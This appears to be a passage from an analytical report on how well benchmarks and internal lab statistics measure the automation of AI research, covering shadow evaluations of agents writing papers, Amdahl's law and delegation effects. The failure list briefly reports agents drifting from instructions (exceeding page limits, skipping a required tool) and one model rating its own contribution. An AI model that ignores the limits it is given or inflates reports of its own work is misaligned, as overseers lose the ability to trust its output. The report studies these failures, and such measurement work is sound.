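The tests cover building and running experiments fairly well, but they cover the rest of the research process thinly. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that most benchmarks cover software engineering, while real research has vaguer goals, takes longer and involves coordinating several projects. Rising scores may show that automation is getting closer, but they don't show how far away it is.

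A defender of the argument can reply that an automated researcher doesn't need every skill on the list. Epoch AI concedes that agents might not have to write memos if they can share results another way, and that future systems might make progress by methods unlike current human research. This is a good reply about communication, but it is less convincing about deciding what to study, because somebody or something still has to choose the experiments.

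### What a known target gives away

A published score shows that the goal is reachable. If an agent's leaf model is stuck at 89%, it makes sense to keep trying because somebody has already reached 91.0%. When the plant scientists were stuck at 89%, they couldn't know whether anything better was possible.

Let r be the probability, before any attempt, that the goal is reachable, and q the chance that a single attempt succeeds if it is. After k independent failures, the probability that the goal is reachable is

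$$P = \frac{r(1-q)^k}{r(1-q)^k + 1 - r}$$

With r = 50% and q = 10%, the probability falls to 26% after ten failures and 11% after twenty. At some point a researcher should give up or change the question, and knowing when takes judgement. With a sound published score, r is 1, and the probability stays at 100% however many attempts fail.

The target also shows the agent when to stop. An agent that reaches 91% has finished, whereas the plant scientists had to decide whether to publish at 91% or work another month in the hope of reaching 94%. A known score helps to expose bugs too, while in new research a poor result could mean either a bug or a bad idea.

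Hiding the published score removes only some of this help. Agents in *AIRS-Bench* don't see the score, but they still get a question that somebody has answered, suitable data and a program that measures success.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, July 2026) tests agents without a target result to reproduce. In its "shadow evaluations", an agent works on the main question of a paper that isn't public yet, and one of that paper's authors grades the agent's work like a conference submission. No model could have read the answer in training or found it online.

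The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One is about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other is about tabular foundation models, which are general models for making predictions from tables. For that paper, the agent had to find a way to detect when new data differ from the data such a model was given. The researchers who wrote the papers also wrote the questions, without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the computing budgets.

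Both agents used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credits for graphics cards, and full web access. They could also send drafts to several AI reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People intervened only to patch a bug in OpenClaw, extend the deadline by a day (included in the six) and ask for more readable drafts. Of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

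The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |

The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The trouble came afterwards, and Kirgis and colleagues identify five failure modes from the logs:

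- Poor judgement about what research needs to be publishable. The agents dropped promising ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. On the tables question, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal could work.
- Uncreative responses to flaws in the research design. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
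- Ineffective backtracking. The agent on the tables question rejected six approaches in the first 14 hours and never started afresh, although it had more than 100 hours left.
- Poor awareness of resources. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.
- Instruction drift. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, and only one agent used its paid credit for the best reviewing tool.

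Two rejections are very little evidence about a success rate. An agent that could get half of its papers accepted would fail twice in a row 25% of the time, and even one with a 78% acceptance rate would do so about 5% of the time. The low grades and the similar mistakes in both runs are stronger evidence than the number of rejections.

The comparison also put the agents at a disadvantage. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already spent months answering the same questions in their own way. The agents had six days, and no human team was tested under the same limit. OpenClaw crashed and restarted 14 times in one run and five in the other, and each restart lost some of the agent's working history. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they disclose this as a possible bias.

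To check whether the OpenClaw harness had caused the failures, the researchers repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out different ideas, and had too little left to test one properly. It found a dataset with real shifts, whereas the first agent had mainly used artificial ones, but it also ended with a negative result and no new contribution. The harness therefore doesn't seem to explain the failures.

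### Unsolved problems with answers that are easy to check

Agents might not need a known answer if they can check their own attempts, as in mathematics. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes mathematical results that OpenAI released from an internal model in October, including formal versions of many of the proofs, which a program can check. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, so the remaining results still needed careful checking.

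Much of AI research has a measurable goal, such as whether a new training method lowers the error. When agents could score their attempts, they beat the original authors on 28 of 48 *FrontierCS 2* tasks. In InnovationEval, however, agents with a measurable goal achieved only 15% of one paper's gain. There are also signs that agents contribute useful ideas inside AI companies. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI researchers credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex had helped to produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

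In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect fast progress on checkable problems such as making models more efficient. They don't think this will lead to explosive progress in general, but they accept that nobody knows how much a leading company depends on open-ended research. If most of its progress comes from raising scores on well-chosen measures, the failures in the shadow evaluations matter much less. The evidence so far supports the view that success on these tests carries over to unsolved problems whose answers can be checked quickly and reliably. The evidence is much weaker for problems where the researcher must first work out what would count as an answer.

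### What limits the speed of research

Even perfect agents would speed up research only as far as the remaining work allows. If they make a share f of the work s times faster, and the steps follow one another, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Kapoor and Narayanan use Amdahl's law to argue that speeding up some parts of research a hundredfold might barely speed up the whole. The effect depends on how much of the work agents speed up. With a hundredfold speed-up on half of the work, research becomes about twice as fast, and with the same speed-up on 90% of it, about nine times as fast.

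OpenAI's November report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how much of this work agents can do. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

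These tasks are more realistic than any benchmark, because researchers needed the results. But OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Suppose agents succeed on 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If researchers delegate one easy task for every four hard ones, the success rate is 24%. If they then learn to delegate equal numbers of each, the rate rises to 45% with no improvement in the agents. The models improved a lot between March and October, so a change in delegation can't explain the whole rise, but nobody can tell from these figures how much it explains.

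A long project also combines many tasks. If a project required five tasks in a row and an agent had a 46% chance of completing each, the agent would finish the project unaided about 2% of the time. With a person to rescue the failed steps, the same agent could still save a lot of work. That seems to be how researchers use agents now. OpenAI's September report found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. It also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, although a planning decision takes few words and can still matter more than a thousand lines of code.

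Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses Epoch AI's scale to measure how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Claude also made the ratings, so the results depend on how well it judges its own contribution.

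The best counterargument is that research is already going faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of METR's most informative evidence because Anthropic redacted it. The Rundown AI reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and that the estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

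If agents caused the whole increase to 1.9, Amdahl's law implies that the work they speed up took at least 1 − 1/1.9, or 47%, of research time beforehand. If they caused only 80% of the increase, the minimum is about 42%. The skills these tests measure may therefore have been a large part of what limited research at Anthropic. But the work agents speed up could also require skills that no reproduction test measures. As agents take over this work, the work they do badly becomes a larger share of what remains. OpenAI expects the same, and adds that the supply of computing power may become a tighter limit.

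Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures that would track automation and its effects more directly. The table lists five of them, along with other factors that could produce the same result.

| Measure | Sign of automation | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Less coding, more checking | New priorities at the company |
| Number of researchers | Fewer people | Less funding |
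| Computing as a share of research spending | A rising share | Dearer chips or larger models |
| What agents may do without approval | More important actions | Looser safety rules |
| Trials with AI-only, human-only and mixed teams | AI-only teams do best | Tasks that happen to suit agents |

No single measure is conclusive, so Chan and colleagues recommend combining them. If a company's researchers stopped coding while its models improved faster, that would be much better evidence of automation than a benchmark score. Surveys of staff are easier to carry out but less reliable. The Rundown AI reports that in OpenAI's survey, the median of 101 respondents said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, but the choice was hypothetical.

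### What a low score shows

The opposite mistake is to treat a low score as proof that agents can't do the work. RECLAIM tested only fairly cheap models and *AIRS-Bench* mostly old ones, so their low scores say little about the best agents of late 2026. Test conditions can also lower a score considerably. Suppose an agent could reproduce 80% of sound papers with enough time. If 10% of the test's targets are faulty, and a quarter of the others need more time than the test allows, the agent scores

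$$0.80 \times 0.90 \times 0.75 = 54\%$$

Running each task only once makes the score noisier but doesn't lower it on average.

Results also depend on a model's settings and harness. Kirgis and colleagues first ran Opus 4.8 without its reasoning mode, and the papers it produced were so poor that the team didn't send them to the reviewers. An earlier model, GPT-5.3 Codex, couldn't use the OpenClaw harness effectively. The team also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited what Fable 5 could do in AI research.

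Whether a failure counts as a lack of ability can depend on how the agent is used. On PostTrainBench, which tests agents on improving small language models, people had to tell GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before its time was up. This is a minor nuisance for a user who can send that message, but a real problem for a company that wants research without supervision, because the agent must notice for itself that the work isn't finished.

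Low scores are more convincing when the task is known to be possible, the agent had time and money left, and a different model in a different harness failed in the same way. The shadow evaluations come fairly close to meeting these conditions. But they are evidence only about the models of mid-2026, and scores on tests such as *AIRS-Bench* have risen quickly.

### Questions to ask of a headline score

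| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What did the agent receive? | Running the authors' code and inventing a method are very different tasks |
| What counted as success? | Partial credit can be high without a single correct result |
| How did the builders choose the tasks? | Removing papers that don't work makes the rest easier |
| Has anyone reached the target under the same limits? | If not, a failure may be the test's fault |
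| Which model and harness, and when? | Either can change the score greatly, and results date within months |
| Is it an average or the best of several runs? | The best run overstates what a user can expect |
| Could the model have seen the paper or the answers? | Memory can replace the skill that the test is for |
| Who checked the results, and how often are they wrong? | A judge's errors can raise or lower the score |
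| How would a person do under the same conditions? | A low score may still be better than an expert's |

OpenAI's researchers chose the tasks behind its 46% success rate, and they could pick ones that suited the agents. The company also estimated the rate itself and published no rate for people given the same tasks. The 46% is good evidence that researchers get useful work from agents, but it doesn't mean that agents could do 46% of the research.
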